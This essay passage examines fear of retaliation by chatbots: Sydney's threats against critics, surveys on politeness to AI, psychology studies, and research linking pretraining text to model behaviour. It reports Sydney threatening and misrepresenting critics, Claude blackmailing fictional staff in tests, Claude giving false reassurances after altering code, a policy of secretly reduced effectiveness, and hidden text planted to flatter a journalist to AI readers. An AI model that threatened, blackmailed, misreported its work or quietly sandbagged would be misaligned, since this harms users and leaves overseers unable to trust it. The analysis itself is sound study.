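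The threat to reputations was slightly more credible. A chatbot that invents a murder allegation can repeat it to a stranger, and the person it accuses may never find out. Tom's Hardware caught Bing's chatbot misrepresenting a media-rating organisation's scores to dismiss Ars Technica and the New York Times. But the chatbot made such claims to one user at a time, and only when someone raised the subject.

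The chatbot could also affect people by influencing its users, even if it never punished its critics. Someone who thought they were freeing it might have tried to break into Microsoft's systems, as one LessWrong commenter expected somebody to do eventually. Fraser's exchange shows that a chatbot with no means of carrying out a threat can still write something dangerous to a person in distress.

Von Hagen told Time that he didn't feel personally at risk of revenge, because the chatbot's capabilities were limited, but that he was "scared in the long term". He kept talking to journalists about it, and O'Brien, Roose and Lazar also went public. People whom the chatbot had frightened into silence would be much harder to find, so we can't conclude from these four cases that its threats generally failed. But the most detailed written account of holding back came from someone the chatbot had never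 threatened.

### Yitz's fear

Yitz, the LessWrong user who deleted tweets about the chatbot, knew it only from conversations that other people had posted. In those conversations, it seemed to have consistent opinions and a personality, and to get "upset" when users showed it what its critics had written. Yitz became reluctant even to use the name Sydney, and described being afraid of making the chatbot angry. A second fear, which Yitz considered worse, was that some future AI might take action against its critics.

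Yitz also explained why this made no sense. The chatbot would never see Yitz's record unless someone brought it up. An aligned AI, meaning one whose goals fit human interests, has no reason to punish people for discussing the dangers of AI, and if an AI is misaligned and powerful enough to act, everyone is doomed whatever they type.

This argument leaves out a hostile AI that could hurt some people but not kill everyone. One commenter, replying to the reassurance that critics wouldn't "die extra hard", asked why a misaligned AI would necessarily kill everybody and raised the similar possibility of one that kept its cult followers. Placating an AI like that might conceivably help, though a few hostile chat logs from a different system are hardly evidence that it would.

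Yitz described what had happened as being "Basilisked", which means that an AI has manipulated someone into behaviours that "benefit it, and hurt humanity". People need to hear about the faults of AI systems to demand better ones, so companies face less pressure when critics censor themselves. Yitz expected that other people were holding back too. This would be a chilling effect, in which people refrain from lawful speech because they fear the consequences.

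The claim about manipulation is weaker. The chatbot had never dealt with Yitz, and there is no evidence that it produced threats to silence people who read about them. It is also unclear what a chatbot that forgot each conversation would gain from a deleted tweet. Microsoft had more to gain, although the threats brought it far worse publicity than Yitz's tweets could have.

Yitz had played a game in which one player, as an AI, tries to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. Yitz had won as the gatekeeper, with money at stake, but now expected to lose to a real AI. Deleting a tweet is a much smaller concession than releasing a dangerous machine, however, so it is weak evidence that someone would do the latter. Yitz published the post despite being nervous about it, so the fear didn't prevent criticism altogether.

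### Why a threat without means still worked

Yitz could accept that the 2023 chatbot was harmless and still worry about a later one with the same grudges and more power. Public criticism might last until then, and deleting it took a few seconds.

Roko's AI was hypothetical, but anyone could read a screenshot in which Sydney found a real person's tweet and responded with hostility. Sydney hadn't hurt von Hagen, so it had shown no ability to punish, but it had shown that a machine could find what someone had written and threaten them over it. Readers could easily imagine a machine carrying out such a threat.

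Knowing how the chatbot worked didn't always keep people from being unsettled by it. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) reports that O'Brien knew it couldn't think or feel, but he told NPR that a person could "intellectualize the basics of how it works" and still be deeply unsettled. Yitz acted on that feeling.

Another commenter under Yitz's post reported a similar process without anxiety. They were aware that retribution was possible and said this awareness affected their incentives. People may therefore hold back without feeling frightened, just as they might avoid criticising a possible future employer.

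### How many people reacted this way

The most useful reply to Yitz separated three worries. The commenter thought the chance of an AI later punishing someone for their opinions was too small to justify self-censorship. They thought it deserved some attention that a search engine's AI might be secretly biased against certain users. They said the same of the chilling effect, but didn't expect a large percentage of people to be "Basilisked" "unless/until instances of AI-retribution become public".

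Another commenter replied that many people on Reddit were already describing this reaction, some without having read about Roko's basilisk. Those people only needed to know that companies train AI on what people write online. The commenter gave no numbers or links, and also said that people were openly turning the idea into memes, so some of the reports may have been jokes.

Other commenters suggested responses other than silence. One planned to keep pointing out the chatbot's mistakes, but kindly, as with a person who is sensitive about them. Another had lost sleep and wondered whether frightened users could sue Microsoft, less for the money than to make companies more careful about releasing such systems.

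The only evidence that the chatbot made people hold back comes from a few users' own accounts, most of them posted on a forum where people had been discussing dangerous AI for years. Roko's basilisk gave these users a ready explanation for their unease, which may have shaped both what they felt and how they described it. Nobody seems to have measured whether people in general criticised the chatbot less after seeing its threats, and the many mocking screenshots suggest that plenty of people did not hold back.

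The commenter's prediction was untested in 2023 because it depended on an AI retaliating in public. That happened later, when an AI agent attacked a software maintainer who had refused it.

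## Politeness to chatbots as insurance

Very few people have admitted to deleting a post out of fear of an AI, but plenty say they thank their chatbot in case the robots take over. The joke is about as old as ChatGPT, released in November 2022. By that December, a Twitter user had written that people who leave out "please" and "thank you" have "clearly never seen a sci-fi movie". Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* quotes the line as an example of a running gag. Burman's *Mind Your Manners* (2025) describes the habit as etiquette mixed with a superstition that an AI overlord might one day know who had been nice to it.

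Politeness is the easiest way to placate a chatbot, so pollsters can find many people who are polite to one. They have trouble telling how many of those people mean anything by it.

### Who the 12% are

The figure journalists repeat most often comes from a December 2024 survey by the publisher Future of 510 people in the United States and 518 in the United Kingdom. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* gives the fullest account. In the US, 51% of respondents used AI, and 67% of those users said they were polite to it. In the UK, 45% used AI, and 71% of those users said they were polite. Most polite users said they were polite because it is nice to be, whoever or whatever they are talking to. The rest, 18% of polite Americans and 17% of polite Britons, said they were polite in case of an uprising.

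Accounts disagree about whether the headline figure of 12% is a share of all respondents or only of the polite ones. TechRadar's summary gives it as "12% of respondents". Government Technology's *How many people are polite to AI* applies it only to polite users, while EnterpriseAM's *Why we're polite to an AI that doesn't care* gives 18% as a share of everyone surveyed.

The 12% figure must be a share of people who use AI, because 18% of 67% is 12% in the US and 17% of 71% is also 12% in the UK. *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants*, in Tom's Guide, gives a breakdown that fits this. It has 55% polite for ordinary reasons and 12% polite because of the uprising, which add up to the 67% who are polite. Another 20% are impolite to save time, and 13% are impolite because they see no point in courtesy. In Government Technology's version, the reasons of 6% of polite users are unaccounted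 for.

The choice makes a large difference to how many people the survey found:

| If the 12% is a share of | Share of all US respondents | People out of 510 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 61 |
| **People who use AI** | **6%** | **31** |
| Polite people who use AI | 4% | 21 |

The middle row is correct. Adding the British respondents brings the total to about 60 people out of 1,028. Even if the roughly 260 American users were a random sample, the 12% could be off by about four percentage points either way.

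I would ignore the Tom's Guide report that the uprising answer fell from 18% in the previous poll. By its figures, 67% of users were polite in that poll too, but TechRadar reports that politeness rose three points among Americans. The 18% looks like the share of polite users who gave the uprising answer in the new survey, mistaken for an older result.

### Jokes and multiple choice

Tom's Guide calls the uprising answer "tongue-in-cheek". That is probably right for many of the 60, but the published results don't show how anyone meant it.

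The format of the question encouraged jokes. Since the four American shares add up to exactly 100%, respondents seem to have picked one of four answers, each combining a behaviour with a reason. Polite people could then give only two reasons, being nice or surviving the uprising. Neither fitted someone who says "please" out of habit or to get better answers, and the uprising was the more entertaining choice. Pollsters also know that a few people will agree to almost anything. In 2013, 4% of American voters told Public Policy Polling that shape-shifting reptilian people control the world.

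The same format could also miss some fear. Someone who is polite mostly from good manners but slightly worried about the future would have picked good manners. So more than 12% of people may feel some unease, though fewer than that may be sincerely afraid.

Many people chose other reasons for being polite when surveys offered them. In June 2024, Talker Research asked 2,000 Americans about their manners towards AI, and 68% of those who called themselves polite said "it's just my way". Another 29% thought everyone deserves manners, human or not. In Britain, 36% of adults in a July 2025 Ipsos survey, *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice*, thought politeness made a helpful answer more likely. That is three times Future's 12%, though the questions differ. Whether they are right depends on the language and the model. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) compared 22,500 prompts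 and replies and found that polite prompts did up to 11% better in English, while assertive ones did better in Spanish.

Talker Research surveyed 2,000 American office workers in March 2026 for a company called TripleTen, and some explained why they were polite to chatbots. One wanted to be "remembered positively when our robot overlords take over", which Talker Research filed under "survival humor". The other published comments were about getting better answers or not becoming a rude person. Talker Research chose these few comments for a press release, so they can't show how common each reason is.

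The most surprising result is from the 2024 Talker Research poll, in which 39% of Americans thought that our past behaviour towards AI would one day be taken into account "somehow". This is closer to basilisk-style fear than a question about manners is, because it concerns whether anything will ever find out what a person did. But "somehow" is vague, and a respondent could have been thinking of vengeful robots or of a company using old chat logs to choose advertisements. Talker Research also didn't ask whether the belief changed how the 39% behaved.

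### How common politeness is

In most surveys, a large share of users are polite. Ipsos found that 67% of British users always or sometimes use polite language, and in the office workers' survey, 86% said "please" and "thank you". The figure was lower in a YouGov survey of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, from June and July 2025. According to KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*, 43% regularly used these words, 18% always did and 17% never did. In the US, more than 40% rarely or never did.

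The wording of the question probably explains some of the gap. Someone who types "please" once a week can truthfully say they sometimes use polite language, even if most of their conversations contain only instructions. Speaking aloud may also make people more polite. The voice company fonio.ai found a "please" or "thank you" in seven out of ten calls to AI assistants, according to TechRadar's *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI*.

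These figures count polite words, not the reasons for them, so they don't measure how much of the politeness is placation. They also leave out people too frightened to use a chatbot and don't show whether polite users avoid criticising chatbots elsewhere.

### "You never know"

On 15 April 2025, an X user wondered how much money OpenAI had lost in electricity costs because people say "please" and "thank you" to its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the next day: "tens of millions of dollars well spent--you never know". Latin Times (2025) suggested that he might be alluding to people who are polite for fear of the consequences. The Bangkok Post ran an article about the exchange titled *Be Nice... Just in Case* (Deb, 2025).

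Altman's remark can be read in other ways. He could have meant that nobody knows whether the models have feelings, which would be moral concern rather than fear. He could also have been making the same joke as everyone else. And he had a business reason to be gracious, because his company's customers had just learned that their politeness cost it money.

Altman's figure was almost certainly not the result of an audit. A "please" inside a request adds very little computation, but a separate "thank you" makes the model produce another reply. In *Small Talk, Big Impact*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) measured the energy used by these replies, running a small open model on 10,000 conversations that ended with thanks. Each reply took 0.245 watt-hours on average, enough to run a 5-watt LED bulb for nearly three minutes. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a reply costs less than 0.004 cents,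 so $10 million would pay for about 270 billion of them. OpenAI's models are presumably larger and use more energy per reply, so Altman's estimate isn't impossible, but it would require a very large number of thank-yous.

More importantly, the user pays none of this directly. Politeness is insurance with a premium of a second or two of typing.

The philosopher Arnet (2025), in *Should You Thank Your AI?*, compares Altman's reasoning to Pascal's wager and finds it weak. He argues that the imagined harm is severe but finite, so more likely concerns can outweigh it. A few polite words would also probably do little to sway an all-powerful machine. He thinks a better reason for courtesy is that people who are rude to humanlike machines might get into the habit of being rude to each other.

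Arnet is right about the wager. As with donations to Roko's AI, nobody knows whether a polite word would help or hurt, since a future AI might resent the wasted electricity. Even if the word takes no effort, a minuscule chance of being spared is no reason to say it if it is just as likely to bring punishment.

### Tempting fate

Few people who thank a chatbot "just in case" have worked any of this out. More likely, they are like the people psychologists have studied who don't believe in luck but still avoid doing things that seem to invite bad luck.

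Jane Risen and Thomas Gilovich ran six experiments on this for *Why People Are Reluctant to Tempt Fate* (2008). In one, participants read about Jon, a student waiting to hear whether Stanford had accepted him. His mother had sent him a Stanford T-shirt. Participants thought he was less likely to get in if he wore the shirt than if he stuffed it in a drawer, although no admissions officer would see it. In another experiment, students imagined a professor picking someone to answer a question in a large class. Those who imagined they hadn't done the reading rated their chance of being picked at 3.43 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.53 for those who imagined they had.

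Risen and Gilovich proposed that tempting fate brings the bad ending to mind, and that people mistake how easily they can imagine something for how likely it is. They found that participants recognised a bad ending more quickly after a story in which someone had tempted fate. In the final experiment, the effect was stronger among participants who had to count backwards while they answered, which left them less attention for second thoughts.

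Attempts to replicate these results have had mixed success. In 2018, Many Labs 2, a large international replication project, repeated the classroom experiment with thousands of people and found an effect about half as large as the original. In 2020, Maya Mathur and colleagues repeated the version with counting in *Many Labs 5*, using a procedure they had worked out with the original researchers. They tested 754 students at four similar universities and found neither the basic effect nor the stronger one under distraction. So tempting fate may shift people's estimates slightly, but the evidence that distraction strengthens the effect is poor.

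These experiments concern what people think will happen, while Risen's *Believing What We Do Not Believe* (2016) addresses why people go along with a feeling they know is wrong. Many theories of judgement assume that people start with a quick intuition and use slower reasoning to correct it if they notice a mistake. Risen argued that noticing and correcting are separate steps, and that people often notice a mistake without correcting it. Yitz showed this acquiescence by deleting tweets over a worry that Yitz disagreed with.

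Her article is a review of earlier research. In one of the experiments that inspired her view, Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein (1994) offered people money for drawing a red jelly bean without looking. One bowl held 1 red bean among 10, and another held, for example, 7 among 100. Many people chose the second bowl at least some of the time. They told the researchers that they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. This is stronger evidence of acquiescence than a superstitious act alone, because the participants acted against odds they said they understood.

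Risen expected people to give in to an intuition more readily when following it takes little effort and ignoring it feels uncomfortable. Being polite to a chatbot fits both conditions. It takes only a word, and years of jokes have linked rudeness to a robot uprising, so leaving out "please" can bring a bad outcome to mind, much as the T-shirt did. Nobody seems to have tested this on chatbot users, but it would explain how a person can laugh at the idea and still type "please".

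It also suggests that people should drop the habit quickly once it becomes a nuisance. In Future's survey, 20% of American users skipped courtesies to keep their requests short. Some of them may never have been tempted to use politeness as insurance, but the others apparently decided it wasn't worth a few extra keystrokes.

### Whether an unseen judge improves behaviour

A second explanation is that people behave better when they feel watched. Someone who imagines that a future AI will read their old chats has, in effect, a judge who sees everything. Psychologists once had striking evidence that even a faint suggestion of such a judge makes people more honest and generous.

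Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts published the most famous study, *Cues of Being Watched Enhance Cooperation in a Real-World Setting*, in 2006. Their colleagues at Newcastle University put money for tea and coffee in an unsupervised box. For ten weeks, the researchers alternated the picture above the price list between flowers and a pair of eyes. They estimated consumption from the amount of milk used. In weeks with eyes, people paid 2.76 times as much per litre of milk as in weeks with flowers.

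A year later, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan tested a supernatural observer in *God Is Watching You* (2007). They had 50 people unscramble sentences. For half of them, some sentences contained words such as "divine", "God" and "prophet". Each person then received ten $1 coins and decided how many to leave for an anonymous stranger. Those who had seen the religious words left $4.22 on average, and the rest left $1.84. A second experiment with 75 people added a group whose sentences contained words such as "jury" and "police".

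| Words in the sentences (second experiment) | Average left for the stranger |
|---|---|
| Religious | $4.56 |
| Police, courts and other civic institutions | $4.44 |
| Neutral | $2.56 |

If these results are right, a reminder of the police works about as well as a reminder of God, and an AI that keeps records could plausibly have the same effect. But both studies were small, and the coffee-room study compared only five weeks of each kind in a single department.

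The watching-eyes effect on generosity has not held up well. Stefanie Northover and colleagues (2017) ran two meta-analyses, one pooling 26 experiments on how much people gave and the other pooling 27 on whether they gave anything at all. Neither found an effect. Keith Dear, Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox (2019) did find an effect on bad behaviour, such as littering and theft. Across 15 experiments with 2,035 participants, pictures of eyes reduced it by 35%. Pictures of eyes may deter bad behaviour without making people more generous, but the 2019 analysis covers fewer experiments, and studies that found no effect are less likely to have been published.

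The research on religious words is similarly disputed. Carlos Gomes and Michael McCullough (2015) repeated the experiment in a preregistered study with a much larger sample, and the religious words made no difference to how much people gave. Shariff, Norenzayan and two colleagues then pooled 93 studies of religious priming with 11,653 participants and concluded that priming makes people more generous and honest, but only if they are religious. Michiel van Elk and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the data using two methods of correcting for unpublished failures. Publication bias seemed to explain the whole effect under one method, but a real effect seemed to remain under the other.

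These studies therefore don't prove that a vague sense of an AI in the background makes people behave well. But they tested pictures and hidden words, which people may barely notice, rather than a conscious belief that a machine will read what they type. A meta-analysis by Alex Bradley and colleagues (2018) found that observation does make people slightly more generous.

The company running a chatbot can keep users' conversations, and its staff may read some of them. A user who stays polite for that reason has an ordinary concern about privacy, but would behave the same way as someone who is polite out of fear of a robot uprising.

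### Whether small courtesies lead to larger concessions

One reason to worry about small acts of placation is that people who agree to a small request often agree more readily to a bigger one later. In a 1966 study, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked householders in California to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front gardens. Of those asked without any earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already accepted a small sign on the same subject. The usual explanation is that people infer from what they have already done that they are the sort of person who does such things.

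On this account, a person who thanks a chatbot in case it takes over might come to see themselves as its subject, and later find it natural to keep quiet about its faults or follow its instructions. But the explanation depends on how people interpret their own behaviour. Most polite users in these surveys attribute their courtesy to good manners, so they should conclude that they are polite people, which gives them no reason to obey a machine.

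The way people treat chatbots when something goes wrong also counts against the idea, because frightened people don't usually abuse or pressure the thing they fear. In a survey by the software company Tidio, nearly 70% of users admitted swearing at a chatbot, according to TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*. Another company, Searchable, analysed 8 million messages that volunteers had exchanged with chatbots between September 2025 and September 2026, and found that 33% of American users swore at or insulted them, according to TechRadar's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*. Both companies have something to sell, and neither result comes from a random sample. But if most users are sometimes polite and a third or more are sometimes abusive, many must be both. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot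 Claude, found that some users respond to a refusal by pressing harder, with claims of urgency or authority.

From 12 November 2026, Anthropic's rules will forbid sustained, pointless cruelty towards its Claude models, according to Mediafax's *Cât de rău ești cu chatbotul tău AI și de ce contează?*. The main penalty is mild, since it only ends the conversation, and the rule exempts ordinary frustration. A user who calms down because of the rule is obeying a company's published terms and need not believe in a vengeful machine.

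None of the surveys measured whether polite users would give up anything they would miss. The 12% in Future's survey were willing to add a word or two, but nobody asked whether they would pay a dollar a month for the same protection, or withhold a bad review of a chatbot that had given them wrong advice. Without such answers, the survey is evidence that the joke is popular and that some people may half mean it, but not that AI systems have gained any leverage over the people who thank them.

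## Silence and praise aimed at future models

A "thank you" to a chatbot usually stays in a private conversation, but a public post can end up in the training data of models that don't exist yet. Some people therefore treat the web as a permanent record that later AI systems will use to judge them. On this view, a post attacking an AI could count against its writer years later, and a kind one might help.

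The idea is much less speculative than Roko's basilisk because companies already train models on public text. It doesn't require anyone to simulate the dead or reason about threats from the future. Yitz had already expressed a similar worry in 2023, that a later AI might act against its critics.

### What a model retains of a post

Companies discard many web pages as spam or duplicates before they train a model, and each remaining passage has only a slight effect on it. The model doesn't contain a file on each writer. It is most likely to reproduce text that appears many times in its training data, so it may recite a famous speech but is unlikely to reproduce an ordinary person's tweet.

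This is less reassuring when the model can search the web, because it can read the post itself, as Bing's chatbot apparently did with von Hagen's. A pseudonym may not help much either. Understanding AI gave 143 words of a new article by its journalist Timothy B. Lee to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had been through only the first stage of training. The model named Lee as the author, although Meta had released it before he wrote the article. But Lee has published a great deal under his own name, which gives a model far more to recognise than a few dozen forum posts would.

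The belief that an AI "can learn what I did" is fairly plausible here, especially for people who write a lot. But it gives little reason to think that the AI would mind what they wrote, could hurt them for it and would treat them better if they had kept quiet.

### Two statements from 2026

In June 2026, Tom McGrath of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, joked with the pseudonymous user roon about not criticising Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Like the survey answer about surviving the robot uprising, the exchange is hard to interpret. It is poor evidence that either man withholds criticism, but it shows that at least one person who studies these models for a living is familiar with the idea.

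In November, *Basilisk-lite*, a LessWrong post by datawitch (2026), gave a more serious discussion of the question "What if future models judge me for my actions towards current models?" A few people had told datawitch that this fear was a reason to avoid interacting with AI at all. They were worried about small things a careless user might do, such as insulting Claude or editing its memories while using it to write code, rather than about having tortured anything.

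datawitch thinks the fear is "massively overstated" and has an unusual reason for saying so. In earlier years, datawitch had treated Claude models with suspicion and contempt, sworn at them under stress and used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. The transcripts are still in an archive that datawitch's current AI agents can search. Over several months, datawitch occasionally asked current Claude models to read the old conversations and say what they thought.

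Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, always condemned the jailbreaks and called them "a real wrong". It was more relaxed about the swearing. The early models had often taken the swearing as a sign of stress and responded with compassion, and Mythos thought they had been right to do so.

This test is more direct than most people have tried, because the models had access to the record. But it is weak, because a chatbot's forgiveness is no better evidence of what it will do than a chatbot's threat. Anthropic trains Claude to play a kind character, and datawitch was the user these agents worked for. The test can't show how they would treat a stranger, or how another company's model would respond to the same transcripts.

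In *sticks and stones and chatbots*, the blogger Dan Davies (2026) asks why Anthropic doesn't simply instruct Claude that words can never hurt it, since the way it processes insults is a design choice. He wasn't writing about fear of future models, but by the same reasoning, whether a future model holds grudges will depend heavily on the people who build it. Companies have good commercial reasons not to sell an assistant that resents its customers. They may fail to get the character they want, as Microsoft did with Sydney, but then nobody can predict what the model would resent, and it might dislike flatterers.

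The fear that datawitch describes also overlaps with guilt. If Mythos is right that jailbreaking an earlier model wronged it, a user has a reason to stop even if no later model ever finds out, whereas someone who stops only because the transcripts are searchable is acting out of fear.

### What chatbots wrote about Kevin Roose

Kevin Roose is the likeliest example of a critic whose public record has counted against him with chatbots. He returned to the subject 18 months after his conversation with Sydney, Bing's chatbot, in *How Do You Change a Chatbot’s Mind?* (The New York Times, 2024). By then, chatbots from companies unconnected to Bing were describing him unkindly. When he asked Llama 3 how it felt about him, its reply included the sentence "I hate Kevin Roose", according to Bhargava's *How To Get Hated by AI*.

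Longreads quotes Roose's explanation. He thought the models had learned to associate his name with the end of a prominent chatbot and concluded that "they saw me as a threat".

The association is likely, because his column went viral and many other outlets wrote about it. The training data of later models probably contained many accounts of Sydney and the journalist whose article came just before Microsoft restricted it. But a model can produce a hostile sentence from such material without seeing anyone as a threat. Llama 3 had no connection to Sydney, which belonged to one of Meta's competitors. It was asked how it felt about a man whom the web connected with a chatbot's downfall, and in most stories a machine in that position would be bitter.

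Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, mocks Roose for treating the models as people who hate him for what he did to one of their own. Bjarnason is right to criticize that reasoning, but Roose's problem was real, because a chatbot that repeats someone's bad reputation can hurt that person, for example when an employer asks it about a job applicant.

A model picks up a person's bad reputation from text, so the reputation appears when someone mentions the person's name, and it should improve when the text does. A grudge would also affect how the model treats the person in unrelated matters, such as help with a spreadsheet, and a few compliments on a web page shouldn't remove it.

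Roose's attempts to repair his standing amount to an informal test of this. He consulted Profound, a firm that analyses how chatbots respond to brand names and how keywords and questions change the answers. He also added text to his website, invisible to human visitors, that praised him to any AI system that read it. Chatbots began to describe him more warmly, as one would expect if they had been repeating a reputation. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told him, "Chatbots are highly suggestible".

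Roose changed the chatbots' answers by supplying flattering text about himself. Complimenting Llama or apologizing to Sydney would have addressed the problem much less directly. Someone who posts admiring remarks about AI in the hope of a good record is therefore using the wrong method, even if chatbots do pass on reputations.

The same weakness lets people damage someone else's reputation. Simple Model's *Is AI Too Gullible to Trust?* cites a warning from Roose's article that manipulating chatbots to favour certain products could become the new search engine optimisation, with AI companies and manipulators trying to outwit each other. A chatbot's description of someone may then depend more on who has written about them than on what that person once wrote about AI.

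### Whether critics get worse help

None of this shows how a model treats a critic who asks it for help, and there seems to be no controlled study of the question. *Does your AI perform badly because you you specifically are*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an informal test. After Claude noticed that a user's prompt was manipulative, the user wondered whether it would now give less thorough answers. Claude replied that it "evaluates requests, not people", and the user opened five new conversations to check. Five conversations are too few to detect a small difference, and manipulating a chatbot isn't the same as criticising it in public.

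Many developers accused Claude of deliberately doing bad work in November 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports the claims and Anthropic's denial. Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, asked one of Google's models to check his code "for subtle sabotage by Anthropic models". According to the model's answer, Claude had quietly added rules to ignore members' preferences about skin tone. Keeper said that about 6.5% of the members who had given preferences about looks lost all of those preferences.

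Kozloski asked a leading question, and his own timeline fits confusion among several AI agents at least as well as it fits a plot. One agent called ethnicity a protected trait, another extended this to skin tone, and a third deleted the preferences after a review agent had said that a human should decide. The rule also removed harmless preferences about freckles. Claude did give Keeper's staff false reassurances about what went wrong. But the accusations concern kinds of work that Claude supposedly dislikes, so they give no reason to think that it singles out people who have criticised it.

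There is better evidence that a company can make a model quietly less helpful. Willison (2026) describes a policy in Anthropic's documentation under which two of its models were to recognise requests about developing advanced language models and limit their own effectiveness without telling the user. After an outcry in June, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. This rule also targeted a task, but it makes the idea of secretly worse service less fanciful because a company had planned it.

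Anthropic's rule against sustained cruelty to Claude still allows criticism and adversarial testing, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (2026).

Researchers could easily test whether a model gives worse answers to critics of AI. They could give it the same requests many times and vary only a note describing the user as a critic of AI, an admirer of AI or a critic of supermarkets. The supermarket critic is a control, since a model might respond coolly to anyone who sounds hostile. If raters who hadn't seen the notes found that only the AI critics got worse answers, frightened users would have a real reason for caution. They still wouldn't know whether the model resented critics or was imitating stories in which machines do.

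### Stories that may teach models to be hostile

Those stories are the basis of a different argument for restraint. If models learn how an AI behaves from what people write about AI, then a web full of stories about murderous machines may help produce one. People who hold back for this reason are worried about what the model will do to everyone, not about being punished themselves, and they would hold back even if it could never identify them.

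The mechanism is plausible. *LLMs roleplay characters* explains that the first chatbots had to play a helpful assistant without any examples of one in their training data, where the only AIs were fictional robots and computers. Today's models have read a great deal about how chatbots behave, and some evidence suggests that they behave similarly.

Anthropic brought the argument to a large audience on 8 May 2026. The company had been investigating why Claude blackmailed fictional staff in its tests, and announced on X that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes a more technical post in which the company points to science fiction.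 Elon Musk asked whether it was therefore Yudkowsky's fault and added, "Maybe me too" (Thubron, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*).

The published evidence is narrower than the announcement. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes two hypotheses. Either later training had accidentally rewarded the bad behaviour, or the model had learned it from the huge amounts of text used in the first stage of training, and later training had failed to remove it. When researchers ran a smaller version of the later training on a smaller model, the behaviour fell only slightly and then levelled off. Anthropic concluded that the first stage was largely responsible.

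This supports the view that the behaviour was there before the later training, but it doesn't identify the texts that caused it. A model could learn blackmail from crime novels or news reports about human blackmailers, and use it when someone is about to replace the model.

Anthropic also trained a model on documents about the character it wants Claude to have and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. But this training could have lowered the rate whether or not stories about AIs behaving badly had caused the problem.

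In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the cause more directly by training four models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent nonhuman characters such as HAL. They trained the other two on ordinary text with about 1% artificial documents added, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

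Tice and colleagues then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with a choice between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers drew some scenarios from articles and similar sources, and wrote their artificial documents about those. They drew the rest from textbooks and wrote no documents about them.

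| What the model learned from | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The experiment shows that what models read about AI can change their choices, but it is less clear that hostile stories make them hostile. A model that picked at random would make the bad choice half the time, so 51% looks more like chance than hostility. The extra documents about bad AIs also didn't change the results on the textbook scenarios. And the blocklist removed friendly and neutral writing about AI as well as the frightening kind, so the experiment can't show that the absence of criticism caused the improvement from 45% to 31%.

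All four models then went through the same further training to make them useful assistants. Afterwards, the model trained on extra documents about bad AIs made fewer bad choices than the one trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. When they added such documents only near the end of the first stage of training, the harm lasted. The benefit of documents about good AIs also lasted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those documents made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained only on ordinary text.

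These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. The results may not hold for the far larger models that companies sell.

Even taken at face value, these results give an individual little reason to delete anything. The documents about bad AIs contained about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the main stage of training. A 50-token post is a hundred-millionth of that, and the whole collection changed one score by six percentage points and the other not at all. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed number of documents is enough to influence a model of any size. If it is, this comparison is less reassuring, but that would be a reason for companies to check their data, and it would hardly help if a few conscientious people stopped posting.

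### What silence costs

The most effective documents in this experiment mentioned danger. Many of them describe an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it. Tice and colleagues think the model trained without discussion of AI did worse because its training data contained very few examples of an AI facing a serious choice. They also needed frank writing about risk to build their scenarios. The one about the successor comes from *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems deceive their developers.

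Companies also have better options than relying on writers to keep quiet. They can remove documents before training or add better ones, as Anthropic and Tice et al. both did. A writer who stays silent keeps one text out of the training data, but also keeps it from everyone who might have acted on it.

Public criticism sometimes gets results. Anthropic dropped its plan for invisible restrictions because people complained loudly. If the users who noticed the policy had stayed silent out of worry about how Claude would remember them, the policy might still be in force.

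The argument for restraint applies best to fiction and speculation about evil machines, and hardly at all to ordinary complaints. "Claude gave me the wrong tax advice" doesn't portray AI as evil. Someone who posts "I don't dare criticise Claude, because it will remember" comes much closer, since they are describing an AI that punishes its critics. If stories about AI are self-fulfilling, people who announce their fear of the permanent record are adding to the kind of text they should least want models to read.

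What models learn still matters. An author choosing between another story of robot revenge and one about an AI that resists temptation could reasonably write the second. But that is a reason to write more, and critics can still say what they like.

### People who post on behalf of chatbots

Some people already write for future models without any apparent fear of them. In September 2025, Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* described users who had become attached to particular chatbot personas and posted on their behalf. Lopez had read through about a year of these users' public posts. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes, in the first person, a similar search through hundreds or even thousands of Reddit accounts.

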